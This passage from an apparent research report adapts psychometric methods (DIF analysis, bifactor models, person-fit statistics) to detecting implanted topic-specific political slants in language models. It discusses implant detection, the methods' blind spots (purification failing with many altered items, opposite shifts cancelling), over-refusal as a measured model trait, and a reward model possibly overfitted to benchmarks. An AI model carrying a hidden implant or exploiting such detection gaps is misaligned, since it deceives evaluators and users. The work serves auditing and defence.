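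Surveys of people raise the same difficulty. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) argues that expecting every item in a survey scale to work alike across groups is often unrealistic, particularly when the items differ in content. It recommends holding a set of anchor items equal across racial groups and letting the other items vary. The accuracy of the estimated difference between groups then depends on how well the anchor items work alike across them.

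*Purification* is a way to select anchors from the data. The evaluator starts by treating all items as anchors, removes those that appear to have DIF, recalculates the general shift from the remaining items, and repeats this until the set stops changing. Suppose the evaluator removes any item that deviates by more than one logit. With five altered items, the evaluator starts from a mean of 0.75, removes those five because they deviate by 1.75, and settles on the correct shift of 0.5. With 25 altered items, the starting mean is 1.75. The altered items now deviate by only 0.75 and the clean ones by 1.25, so the evaluator removes the clean ones and settles on 2.5, which is stable but wrong.

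Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran a DIF analysis with about 100 language models as respondents. They grouped responses by test language, so the same models appeared in every group. They compared English with translated versions of MGSM, a school mathematics benchmark, and Global MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. They chose anchors from the data, taking the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They traced the variation in difficulty to specific items rather than whole languages. Some mathematics items kept nearly the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved across almost the full range.

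Translation alone could likewise cause DIF in a political questionnaire given in two languages, so an evaluator should compare a suspect model with its predecessor in the same language. If translation shifted most items in the same direction, the median would mislead the evaluator even if nobody had tampered with the model.

*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that even one anchor with DIF can make results misleading, and that penalised methods, including Schauberger and Mair's, implicitly assume that many items are free of DIF. The paper develops significance tests and confidence intervals that don't require known anchors, using the same smallest-sum criterion as the median. This addresses a second weakness of purification and penalties. An evaluator who selects anchors from a set of answers, then tests the other items on the same answers as if the anchors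 had been known all along, will generally understate the uncertainty.

### DIF as a second dimension

A common explanation of DIF is that an item measures something besides the intended trait, and that the groups differ on it. Xu (2018), in *Assessing Measurement Invariance and Latent Mean Differences with Bifactor Multidimensional Data*, associates this view with several researchers, including Shealy and Stout (1993). In the terms of the bifactor model, the log odds of a liberal answer become

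a(θ - b) + gδ

where δ is the respondent's position on the topic's specific factor and g is how strongly the item depends on it. If two groups have the same θ but their average positions on δ differ by m, an analysis with only one dimension will show a shift of about g × m on each of the topic's items. The five deviations of two logits in the example could thus be DIF in five items, or a single difference of 2 on a specific factor where each item has g = 1.

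Stewart and colleagues' comparison of 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models provides evidence that a second dimension can look like DIF. They sorted the models into three bands by overall refusal ability and flagged 13 of 398 HarmBench items with the Mantel-Haenszel method. The benchmark mixes direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When they scored the three types separately and matched models within each type, only one item remained flagged.

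One explanation is that the overall score had matched models with different profiles, such as a model strict about copyright with one strict about direct requests. But Stewart and colleagues caution that real differences between the developers could also have disappeared, because the separate scores come from the same items they were testing. The groups are also small, and models from one developer are not independent of one another.

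The choice of matching score therefore strongly affects whether an evaluator can find an implant. Matching on the general tilt keeps the topic deviation visible. If the evaluator instead matches on the score for the altered topic, the deviation becomes impact on the topic's own scale, and no item stands out because all five have moved together. Matching within a topic is useful for finding a single odd item among several on the same subject.

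Shealy and Stout's procedure, SIBTEST, can also test several items as a bundle. It matches the groups on other items, correcting for error in the matching score, and then compares their total scores on the bundle. If an evaluator treated each topic as a bundle, five modest shifts in the same direction would combine into one stronger signal. Shifts in opposite directions would cancel out, so a single test of gun control might miss an implant that made a model more liberal on handguns and more conservative on rifles.

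Ordinary models are uneven, which complicates all of these comparisons. Xu generated data for two groups from bifactor models and analyzed them with a single-factor model. Ignoring one specific factor that affected only a few items did little harm, but ignoring several could lead to wrong conclusions about whether the items worked the same way in both groups and how far the groups differed on the general factor. Fitting the correct bifactor model avoided most of the bias, but estimation often failed to converge with complex structures and small samples. Language models probably resemble the case with several specific factors, since they deviate on many topics at once.

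### Artefacts and real differences in meaning

An item can show DIF because the measurement went wrong or because the groups really relate to the issue differently. Binding, Koedam and Steenbergen (2023), in *The comparative meaning of political space*, separate these two causes for political parties, using a survey in which 191 experts placed 129 Western European parties on 21 issues. Their model has an economic and a cultural ideological dimension and allows for four sources of DIF. The last column of the table lists possible counterparts in language models.

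| Source of DIF | In the party data | Possible counterpart in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Some experts' placements are noisier than others' | Judge models score the same response differently |
| Response style | Experts in different countries use the answer scale differently | A model agrees with most statements |
| Meaning of the issue | An issue follows different dimensions in different countries | An issue follows left-right views in one developer's models and national loyalties in another's |
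| Idiosyncratic position | A party departs from its ideology on one issue | A topic deviation |

The first two sources are artefacts and the other two are real. The meaning of European integration, for example, varies between countries. In the United Kingdom it mainly followed the cultural dimension, while in Greece parties disagreed about it mainly on economic grounds. Core economic issues such as income redistribution worked almost identically everywhere.

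Binding and colleagues modeled idiosyncratic positions by giving each party a separate adjustment on each issue, an idea they borrowed from the stable deviations of Lauderdale and colleagues. Some adjustments were large, particularly on the role of religion in politics, urban and rural interests, regional policy, the environment and social lifestyle. They could distinguish the adjustments from the experts' errors because several experts had rated each party on each issue.

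An evaluator of language models can do the same with several judges and wordings. It is harder to distinguish a change in an item's meaning from an idiosyncratic position on it. This depends on whether the item discriminates differently in one group, which the evaluator can only see by comparing several models with different general tilts.

### Humans and language models

Researchers who give human questionnaires to language models rely on *measurement invariance*, the condition that people and models with the same position on a trait have the same distribution of answers. Psychologists usually test it in steps. *Configural invariance* requires that the same items belong to the same factors in both groups. *Metric invariance* also requires equal loadings. *Scalar invariance* adds equal intercepts, so that an item has the same average answer in both groups at a given level of the trait. Uniform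 DIF violates scalar invariance, and non-uniform DIF violates metric invariance.

An early test failed before the second step. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023, cited in other papers as Dorner and colleagues) gave personality questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They first compared each model's scores on ordinary and reversed items to measure its tendency to agree with statements regardless of content. On the five-point answer scale, this bias averaged close to zero among about a million human respondents, but was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models.

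They then asked the models to answer a second questionnaire as 100 different characters. The answers did not reproduce the five personality factors found in human data, and none of the human factor models fitted them acceptably. The researchers did not test for equal loadings because they had no sound model to start from. The three language models are now old, but agreement bias is still a useful example of an artefact. On a political questionnaire, it would produce liberal DIF on items where "agree" is the liberal answer and conservative DIF on the rest.

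Newer models reproduce more of the expected factor structure. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave four models information about real people and had them complete a personality questionnaire as those people. One model, Gemma 4 31B, reproduced the expected grouping of items into five traits however much information it received. But no comparison between people and their simulated versions reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, which were often stronger for the simulated versions. This fits the stronger general factor that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found in models playing employees.

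*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) uses both human and model-generated answers but does not test for invariance between the two sources, and it acknowledges that invariance was not established.

These studies used personality and similar questionnaires, mostly with models playing characters, so they don't show that political items work differently for people and models. But they do make it risky to assume that the items work the same way for both. Aldahoul and colleagues placed language models and voters on one scale, so an evaluator can describe a model's position relative to strong Democrats and strong Republicans. If questions about abortion work differently for models in general, every model could appear to deviate on abortion when compared with voters. Comparing a suspect model with other language models would remove a difference that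 all of them share.

Invariance between models needs checking because developers train their models on different data and to different degrees. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides some indirect evidence of invariance. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviours that vary among language models, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and found five factors. When Contreras left out each of the 17 developers in turn, 90% to 100% of the retained items stayed with their original factor. This suggests that the grouping of items does not depend on any one developer. The verbosity factor is a partial exception, because it changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

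It does not test for equal loadings or intercepts, though, and the results depended heavily on question format. Direct questions and multiple-choice scenarios about the same behaviours ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of -0.07.

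## What counts as a respondent and how many are needed

Bifactor and DIF analyses both work from differences between rows of answers. Each row might come from a distinct model, one of many runs of the same model, a character that a model plays (a *persona*), or a version of a model with extra training (a *fine-tuned variant*). Statistical software will estimate factors from any of these, but what the factors describe depends on which kind of row the researcher uses.

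| Rows | Source of the differences | What a factor describes |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct models | Developers' data and training | Answers that vary together across models |
| Runs of one model | Random sampling | Answers that change together when the model runs again |
| Personas | Descriptions in the prompt | Opinions that the model gives to the same kinds of people |
| Fine-tuned variants | The extra training data | Answers that this training moves together |

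An evaluator needs to compare distinct models to tell whether a suspect model's deviation is unusual, because only that comparison shows how far ordinary models deviate.

### Runs, personas and variants as respondents

Suppose an evaluator asks one model 40 questions in separate conversations and repeats the questionnaire 100 times. The answer to question 1 in run 17 is no more related to the answer to question 2 in run 17 than to the answer to question 2 in run 58. Because the grouping into runs is arbitrary, the items do not correlate across runs and there is no factor to find. If the model answers all 40 questions in one conversation, earlier answers can influence later ones and a factor may appear, but it will reflect consistency within a conversation.

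Pooling runs from several language models produces correlations, but they all come from differences between the models' average answers. Each model contributes one profile of 40 averages. Two profiles define a line, three define a plane, and K profiles span at most K − 1 dimensions, no matter how many runs are averaged. A bifactor model with eight topics has nine factors, so it needs profiles from at least ten language models.

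Runs can serve as respondents for a narrower question, such as whether a model answers an item differently from its predecessor. Five hundred runs of each would answer that, but they would not show whether the difference is large compared with the differences among ordinary models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* separates runs from models when it compares languages, subtracting each English answer from the Chinese answer that the same model gave to the same item in the same repeat.

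Personas raise a different problem. In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, four models answered a depression questionnaire as people of different demographic groups. Some items showed DIF by gender, but the patterns differed from those in human data. The result reflects how the models portray men and women. A political factor extracted from personas' answers would likewise reflect how a model portrays voters. If the model gives every gun owner conservative views on everything, the general factor will be strong even if the model has no tilt when it answers without a persona.

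Personas are more useful as matched conditions. An evaluator could give a suspect model and its predecessor the same 200 persona descriptions and look for a topic on which the two models' answers differ regardless of persona.

When the respondents are fine-tuned variants, the researcher's choice of training data determines the factors. A collection such as AuditBench is useful for testing a detection method but gives little information about how far ordinary models deviate.

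### Six models in 630 rows

The item response study by Wachter and colleagues shows how runs can pass for respondents. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social issues, had eight experts and peers review them, and put them to six models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3.2 1B, and a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each. The models answered in their own words, and another model sorted each answer into one of four levels of agreement or marked it as a refusal to take a side.

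The analysis has two stages. The first estimates how likely a model is to refuse an item:

P(refusal) = exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β)))

This is the usual item response curve, with α and β in place of a and b, and with θ as a tendency to refuse. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, evidently a misprint, since it would give negative probabilities whenever θ exceeds β.)

The second stage uses only the answers that took a side, and its θ is a position from left to right. Its *generalised partial credit model* extends the curve to ordered options. For two neighbouring options, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the standard version uses the same formula to give the probability of the higher one, given that the answer is one of the two. Each step between options has its own β.

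The refusal rates differed enormously:

| Version | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.55% | 55.02% |
| Left-leaning | 0.42% | 3.54% |
| Right-leaning | 1.66% | 12.56% |

Separating refusals from opinions improves on questionnaires that force a choice, though the conclusion Wachter and colleagues draw about opinions is less secure. Both original models fell between their slanted versions on the left-right scale, and the researchers infer that ordinary models are less biased than earlier studies suggest. But a model with a considerable tilt could still fall between two versions deliberately pushed to either side. GPT-3.5's position also rests on the 7% of its answers that took a side, or about eight of the 105 items per run, and those items are unlikely to be typical.

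The six models are not very distinct either. The slanted versions were trained on a few dozen examples at most, and they also ran with a standing instruction to reflect leftist or conservative values. Wachter and colleagues say this instruction accounted for most of the slant. Their data therefore come from two base models in three conditions, and the left-right factor largely describes a contrast the researchers created.

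They ran each model 105 times to satisfy a rule of thumb that a study should have at least five respondents per item. That rule calls for 525 respondents, and six models with 105 runs each make 630 rows. But the rule assumes independent respondents, and runs of one model resemble each other. The standard correction divides the number of rows by the *design effect*:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

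Here n is the number of rows, m is the number of rows per model, and ρ (rho) is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance that lies between models rather than between runs of the same model. If ρ is 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 104 × 0.9 = 94.6, and the 630 rows are equivalent to about 7 independent respondents. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 12.

More runs per model would hardly increase the effective number of respondents, which approaches the number of models divided by ρ as m grows. With ρ at 0.9, ten runs per model would have given 6.6 effective respondents, compared with 6.7 for 105 runs.

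In the worldview data that Lopez-Sola and colleagues collected, disagreement rates of 13% within models and 22% between them imply a ρ of roughly 1 − 13/22 = 0.41 for a typical question. Their 80 runs of eight models would then be equivalent to about 17 independent respondents. Even that number is too high for factor analysis, because the formula concerns the precision of an average, whereas correlations between separately asked items depend only on the eight profiles.

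The item estimates from Wachter and colleagues show signs of this problem. The axis on their plot of discriminations for the refusal stage runs to 30, whereas the examples in earlier sections used values from 0.2 to 2. At a discrimination of 30, the chance of refusal would rise from 5% to 95% over a fifth of a unit of θ. We would expect estimates that large if the 630 rows form a few tight clumps that some items separate almost perfectly.

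The study's appendix of item estimates contains no DIF test between GPT and Llama, and such a test would have had only one base model in each group.

### Model families and false general factors

Distinct models can be related too. Many share a developer, a base model or training data, and a researcher who ignores these clusters can misread what a general factor means. Strauss and Preacher demonstrated this with simulated data in *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*. They generated answers to 24 items for 7,500 people grouped into 250 clusters, as pupils are grouped into schools. Clusters differed from each other on a single factor and people within a cluster differed on four correlated factors, so there was no bifactor structure at either level.

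The researchers varied the intraclass correlation, the correlation between the four factors, and how well the factors explained the items. This gave 12 conditions with 500 datasets each, and they fitted an ordinary bifactor model to every dataset. The table shows average loadings from the conditions in which the factors explained 64% of the variance at both levels.

| Intraclass correlation | Factors correlate at 0.35: general, specific loading | Factors correlate at 0.70: general, specific loading |
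|---|---|---|
| 0 (calculated) | 0.47, 0.64 | 0.67, 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.52, 0.61 | 0.68, 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 0.59, 0.54 | 0.71, 0.37 |

The first row comes from a formula that also reproduces the simulated averages. If c is the intraclass correlation and r the correlation between the four factors, the squared general loading is 0.64(c + (1 − c)r) and the squared specific loading is 0.64(1 − c)(1 − r). When r is 0.70, most of the general loading comes from the correlation between the factors, so clustering adds little, but it adds much more when r is 0.35.

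The formula also covers a case that Strauss and Preacher did not simulate. Suppose developers differ in general tilt, but models from the same developer differ independently on each topic. If 30% of the variance lies between developers, the general loading will be √(0.64 × 0.30) = 0.44. This general factor describes a real difference between developers, but an evaluator who used it to compare two models from one developer would wrongly expect the model that is more liberal on taxes to be more liberal on guns as well.

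Strauss and Preacher found a similar pattern in the mathematics and science scores of 8,074 American pupils from 211 schools. When they separated the school and pupil levels, one factor was enough to describe the schools, but the pupils needed two, one for mathematics and one for science. A bifactor model that did not separate the levels fitted very well and gave an explained common variance of 0.88 and an ω_h of 0.93. The researchers had adjusted its standard errors for clustering, a common correction that does not change the loadings.

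Differences between model families can be visible in language model data. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, analysed thousands of models' results on MMLU. On questions about government and politics, models with similar average scores fell into separate bands when plotted against estimated ability, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. The bands nearly merged when the researchers weighted each question by its discrimination. They caution that their method of estimating ability makes this merging almost inevitable, so it isn't evidence that the family differences disappeared.

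### How many a bifactor model needs

A simulation study of bifactor models found that 500 respondents were often enough for the estimation to converge and give acceptable results. The number needed depended on the number of specific factors, the number of items, the size of the loadings, the strength of the general factor, and whether every item on a topic had the same ratio of general to specific loading. In 55 of the study's 960 conditions, the researchers could not obtain 500 proper solutions in 5,000 attempts.

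With general loadings of 0.6 and specific loadings of 0.3 in the 40-item questionnaire, the only evidence of a topic factor is that items on the same topic correlate 0.09 more strongly than items on different topics. That difference could easily be chance with 50 models, where the standard error is about 0.07, but it is easy to detect with 500 models, where the standard error is about 0.02.

If the loadings are the other way round, the difference is 0.36, about five times the standard error even with 50 models. A panel of 50 might therefore be enough to show that large topic deviations exist. The loadings for individual items would still be imprecise, especially since these standard errors assume continuous scores. Agree-or-disagree answers carry less information.

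### How many a DIF test needs

The reliability of DIF tests also depends on sample size, as *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) stresses. A test can miss large shifts when there are few respondents and can flag trivial ones when there are very many, so an evaluator should report the size of a shift as well as its statistical significance.

The required group size depends on how large a shift the test must detect. If about half of each group gives the liberal answer to an item, the difference in log odds between two groups of n respondents has a standard error of about √(8/n). For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, the shift must be about 2.8 times its standard error, or about 4.1 times when testing 40 items with a correction for multiple tests. The table also accounts for large shifts moving answers away from an even split,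 which makes each answer less informative.

| Uniform shift | Respondents per group, one item chosen in advance | Respondents per group, any of 40 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 logits | 255 | 540 |
| 1 logit | 67 | 140 |
| 2 logits | 20 | 42 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the evaluator knows every respondent's θ and that the respondents are independent. If 90% of respondents give the liberal answer, as often happens with language models, detecting a small shift takes nearly three times as many respondents.

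Dhar and colleagues tested for DIF using groups of about 100 models answering in different languages. They flagged an average of 48.3% of the items on the mathematics benchmark and 31.8% on the general knowledge benchmark. The average shifts across all tested items were 1.14 and 1.50 logits, respectively, so about 100 models can be enough to detect DIF when the shifts are large.

But both groups must be known in advance. An evaluator who suspects that some models in a panel share an implant but doesn't know which ones needs a method that sorts the respondents into groups while it looks for DIF. Two papers test such methods on simulated respondents. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) uses samples of 1,000 and 5,000, and *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026) uses sample sizes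 including 500 and 1,000.

The second paper reports how often its method put respondents in the wrong group. When 10% of respondents belonged to the smaller group, the error rate was about 10%, which is no better than assigning everyone to the larger group. When the two groups were equal in size, the error rate was about 37%. Larger samples barely reduced either error rate, so adding respondents might not help much in finding the altered models.

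### The size of published panels

| Panel | What the items measure | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Faulborn and colleagues | Political opinions | 11 |
| Sakhawat and colleagues, main audit | Political opinions | 26 |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Political opinions | 43 |
| Barmettler | Political opinions | 66 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | Ability | 156 |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | Safety | 192 |
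| Ilić and Gignac | Ability | 591 |
| Hardy and colleagues | Ability | over 4,000 |
| Takayama and Shimizu | Knowledge | 6,544 |

All of the political panels have far fewer than 500 models. The larger panels use public benchmark results, and no comparable archive of political answers seems to exist.

Takayama and Shimizu point out that their 6,544 entries are not independently developed model families. The design effect gives a rough estimate of how much this reduces the effective sample size. If the entries came from 30 equally large families with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, they would carry about as much information as 100 independent models. The political panels include fewer closely related models. If the 43 models came from developers with about three models each, the same correlation would make them equivalent to 27 independent models.

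Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well item response methods work on such data in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks and compared four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions. Traditional methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and faster methods could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were far from normally distributed. A 40-item political questionnaire is small enough for the traditional methods, but those methods do not make up for having too few models.

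### Multilevel models

Strauss and Preacher recommend multilevel factor models, which estimate one set of factors for differences between clusters and another for differences within them. Their simulation and school data each had more than 200 clusters. In a political panel, the clusters are developers or base models. There are probably a few dozen of these at most, which is too few to estimate a detailed factor structure between clusters.

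A simpler alternative is to subtract each developer's average from its models' answers and analyse what remains. This removes differences between developers, including any general tilt that all of one developer's models share. It also leaves few independent differences in a small panel. The 25 models in Contreras's study came from 17 developers, so only eight would remain. A less demanding check is to leave out one developer at a time, as Contreras did, and see whether the factors still appear.

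### Probabilities in place of answers

A language model assigns a probability to each option before it picks one, and an evaluator who records only the answer discards those probabilities. Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response framework fits one item response model to a mixture of probabilities and ordinary right-or-wrong answers. Each probability enters the likelihood formula directly, in place of a 0 or 1.

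In the simulations, the error in the item estimates fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it took four times as many models. For the same number of models, probabilities gave smaller errors than ordinary answers. Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 with ordinary answers improved the estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with ordinary answers. But adding a few models with ordinary answers to 100 with probabilities made the estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier ordinary answers equal weight.

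The size of the benefit depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and the researchers assumed that noise level rather than estimating it from real models. Even a perfectly measured probability is only equivalent to an unlimited number of runs of the same model. For estimating an item's average, this makes each model worth 1/ρ models that answer once, which is two models if ρ is 0.5 and only 1.1 if ρ is 0.9. As Takayama and Shimizu note, querying the same model again reduces noise but does not create another independent respondent.

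Probabilities are often unavailable as well. Some companies do not release them, and a model that reasons before answering has no single probability for its final answer at the outset. An evaluator can instead estimate the probability from repeated runs, but this takes more computation.

Mixing probabilities with ordinary answers can also bias the estimates. For 22 models with both kinds of data, Takayama and Shimizu found that the ordinary answers tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the gap disappeared when they replaced each set of probabilities with its most probable option. In a political panel, a model that slightly favours the liberal option on every item would look moderate from its probabilities and strongly liberal from its most probable answers. If probabilities were available only for one company's models, those models could seem to have a different tilt for this reason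 alone.

### Bayesian priors

A Bayesian analysis can use a prior to make up for some missing data. Suppose the evaluator expects general loadings of about 0.6, give or take 0.2, and a sample of 50 models yields an estimate of 0.2 for one item, with a standard error of 0.14. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared uncertainty (25 for the prior and 51 for the data) gives 0.33, with a third of the weight on the prior. With 500 models, the standard error would be about 0.04 and the result about 0.22.

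The prior stabilises the estimate, but it would also partly hide an item whose loading really is unusually low. Human surveys are a doubtful source for priors because questionnaires often work differently for people and language models. A more defensible assumption is that items on the same topic have similar loadings. At the extreme, setting them equal within each topic reduces the bifactor model's 80 loadings to 16. No study appears to have tested such priors on a panel of political answers.

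An evaluator may not need the loadings, only an estimate of how widely ordinary models vary on a topic. Existing panels are large enough to give a usable estimate of this, though too small to support a detailed bifactor model. With 43 independent models and roughly normal scores, the standard deviation of models' deviations on a topic has a relative error of about 11% (approximately 1/√(2 × 42)). The error is about 22% with 11 models, and about 14% if family ties reduce the 43 models to the equivalent of 27.

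## Testing one model for a topic deviation

An evaluator who suspects a single model of a topic deviation has only one row of answers, so there are no groups to compare and no correlation to calculate. Exam boards have a similar problem when one candidate may have seen some of the questions in advance. They examine *person fit*, which is how well one respondent's answers match the predictions of the fitted statistical model.

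Poor fit may be harmless on a questionnaire without right answers, although on an exam it often suggests guessing or cheating. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* gives the example of a health survey, where a patient's answers may fit poorly because the patient has severe problems in only one area of life. A political topic deviation produces the same kind of misfit, whether or not someone implanted it.

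### From a reference panel to a prediction

The evaluator can proceed in five steps:

1. Give the questionnaire to a reference panel of other language models, and estimate each item's location and discrimination from their answers.
2. Hold those item values fixed.
3. For each topic in turn, estimate the suspect's general tilt θ from its answers on all the other topics.
4. Use the item response curves to predict the suspect's liberal rate on the omitted topic, and subtract the prediction from the observed rate.
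5. Repeat this for every model in the panel, leaving each one out of the panel in turn, to learn how large such gaps usually are.

If step 3 did not omit the tested topic, Model B's one odd topic would lower the predicted liberal rate to 70% for every topic. With that topic's answers omitted, the prediction for it is 80%, which matches B's other answers. The odd topic still distorts the other seven predictions, because each uses 30 ordinary items and the five odd ones. As a result, B appears 11 points too liberal on every ordinary topic. Like DIF analysis, the procedure therefore requires most topics to be unaffected.

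Fixing the item values in advance keeps the suspect model's answers from influencing the standard for judging them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, tested how much this helps. They took 18 language models' results on ability benchmarks and relabeled a small share of weak models' failures on hard questions as successes. They then calculated a standardized residual for each result, (X − P)/√(P(1 − P)), where X is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and P is the predicted chance of success. With item values from the original data, a falsified success had a larger residual than a genuine result more than 99.5% of the time. Detection was worse when they re-estimated the item values from the altered data, because the falsified results had shifted the estimates. The test was easy because they had falsified the least likely successes.

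The panel can also contain altered models that nobody knows about. *A Two-Step Method Based on lz\*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) cites a simulation in which a person-fit test caught 96% of careless respondents when they made up 10% of the sample, but only 76% when they made up 30%. The paper's method first sorts respondents into clusters, then estimates item parameters from the careful cluster only. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (Itaya and Hayashi, 2025) keeps every respondent but gives less weight to improbable answer patterns. Either method could help if several models in a political panel were derived from the same altered model.

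People would make a poor reference panel. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* estimated item values from 6,245 Korean adults' answers about their digital skills, then used them to score a language model playing 1,300 personas. On 12 of the 14 items, the model's answers were much more predictable than the item values implied. When the same persona answered again, the answers varied only about a third as much as expected. An evaluator who took the expected noise from human data would overestimate it and could miss a real deviation.

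### An overall misfit score

One of the most popular person-fit statistics is l_z:

l_z = Σ(X_j − P_j)w_j / √(Σw_j²P_j(1 − P_j)), where w_j = ln(P_j/(1 − P_j))

X_j is 1 if the respondent gave the liberal answer to item j and 0 otherwise, and P_j is the predicted probability of that answer. The weight w_j is positive when a liberal answer is likely and negative when it is unlikely, so every surprising answer lowers the total. If the evaluator knew θ exactly and the questionnaire were long, l_z would follow a standard normal distribution for respondents who fit the model, and 5% of them would score below −1.645.

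In practice, the evaluator estimates θ from the same answers. The estimate moves towards whatever the respondent said, which hides some of the misfit and makes l_z vary less than a standard normal variable. Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001, and Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives a simpler form of it. The quantity under the square root becomes

Σw_j²P_j(1 − P_j) − (ΣP′_j w_j)² / I

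P′_j is the slope of the item's curve at the estimated θ. I is the information about θ in the answers, and 1/I is approximately the variance of the estimate. The subtracted term is never negative, so the correction can only move l_z further from zero.

An invented questionnaire has 40 items, all with a discrimination of 1. A respondent at θ = 0 has an 80% chance of a liberal answer on 30 of them and a 20% chance on the other ten. A suspect model gives 22 liberal answers on the 30 items and four on the ten. Its total of 26 equals the expected total at θ = 0 (24 + 2), so its estimated θ is 0. The numerator of l_z is 1.39 × (22 − 24) − 1.39 × (4 − 2), or about −5.5. The uncorrected variance is 12.3, which gives an l_z of −1.58. The correction subtracts 3.1 from the variance and gives an l_z of −1.83, which is below the −1.645 threshold.

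The evaluator can't tell from that result where the suspect departs from the prediction. Any model with 22 and four liberal answers gets −1.83, whether the surprising ones all concern guns or are scattered over eight topics. On a questionnaire where every item has the same curve, as in the example of Models A and B, l_z can't detect a problem at all, because the weights are all equal and the estimated θ makes the differences between observed and predicted answers add up to zero.

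Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly point out that the correction also relies on having many items. In Sinharay's simulations, a common version of the corrected statistic flagged 1.7% of normal respondents at the nominal 1% level with 12 items, and 1.3% with 72. Using a different estimator of θ and leaving out an unnecessary adjustment that some software makes lowered the rates to 1.2% and 1.1%. Sinharay recommends statistics like l_z for detecting misfit of an unknown kind. He notes that a more specific test may be more powerful when the evaluator knows what to look for.

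### A residual for each topic

For topic deviations, a more specific test adds up the differences between observed and predicted answers within one topic:

R_k = Σ(X_j − P_j), over the items on topic k

Kogut (1988), in *Asymptotic distribution of an IRT person fit index*, proved that such sums are jointly normal in long tests when all items have the same discrimination. Their variances depend on whether θ is known or estimated. If the estimate comes from the other topics, its error is independent of the answers on topic k and adds to the variance:

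variance of R_k = ΣP_j(1 − P_j) + (ΣP′_j)² × variance of θ

Suppose five of the 30 mostly liberal items in the invented questionnaire form one topic, and the suspect answered all five conservatively. Its θ estimated from the other 35 items is 0.79, which gives a 0.90 probability of a liberal answer on each of the five. Five conservative answers would then occur about once in 90,000 times, while an l_z of −1.83 or lower occurs about once in 30. Uncertainty about θ increases the variance of the topic's residual by only about a tenth.

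According to *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, many methods for finding exam candidates who knew some questions in advance compare the ability estimated from secure questions with the ability estimated from suspicious ones. For a language model, the evaluator would compare the θ estimated from questions on one topic with the θ estimated from the rest.

The closest existing use on language models concerns ability and preference benchmarks, not politics. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions in 32 subsets. They had excluded models that answered too similarly, which is a useful precaution because few language models are independent. They estimated the item values, held them fixed, estimated each model's ability separately on each subset, and subtracted the model's own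 average. Reward models, which developers use to score other models' responses, did better than their own average on preference benchmarks and worse on factual ones. The typical departure was 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale where models' abilities have a standard deviation of about 1.

In a narrower test, Land and Bikel identified questions whose official answer was probably wrong, then checked which models agreed with those answers. Their clearest anomaly was Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model that agreed 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data might have included the questions, or its developers might have optimized it too closely for the benchmark. Land and Bikel say the answers alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

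No study appears to have applied l_z or topic residuals to a language model's political answers.

### Sampling error and ordinary variation

A large residual can be statistically certain and still be ordinary. Suppose the panel predicts that a suspect will give the liberal answer 80% of the time on one topic, and the suspect does so in 50 of 100 answers. The standard error from sampling is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, so the gap of 0.30 is 7.5 standard errors, which chance variation between runs can't plausibly explain.

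But ordinary models also deviate on single topics. If their deviations have a standard deviation of 0.15, the total standard error is √(0.04² + 0.15²) = 0.155, and the absolute value of z is only 1.9. About one ordinary model in 19 would deviate at least that far in either direction. This second z tests whether the suspect differs from its prediction by an unusual amount, whereas the z of 7.5 tests only whether it differs at all.

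Health services distinguish the same two questions when they compare death rates between hospitals. In *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023) compared methods for identifying outliers, using British data on heart procedures. A method that assumed all hospitals had the same underlying death rate flagged several more outliers than methods that allowed for ordinary differences between hospitals. The methods that allowed for these differences still disagreed with each other. Among 41 hospitals that performed heart surgery, they flagged three in total and agreed on only one.

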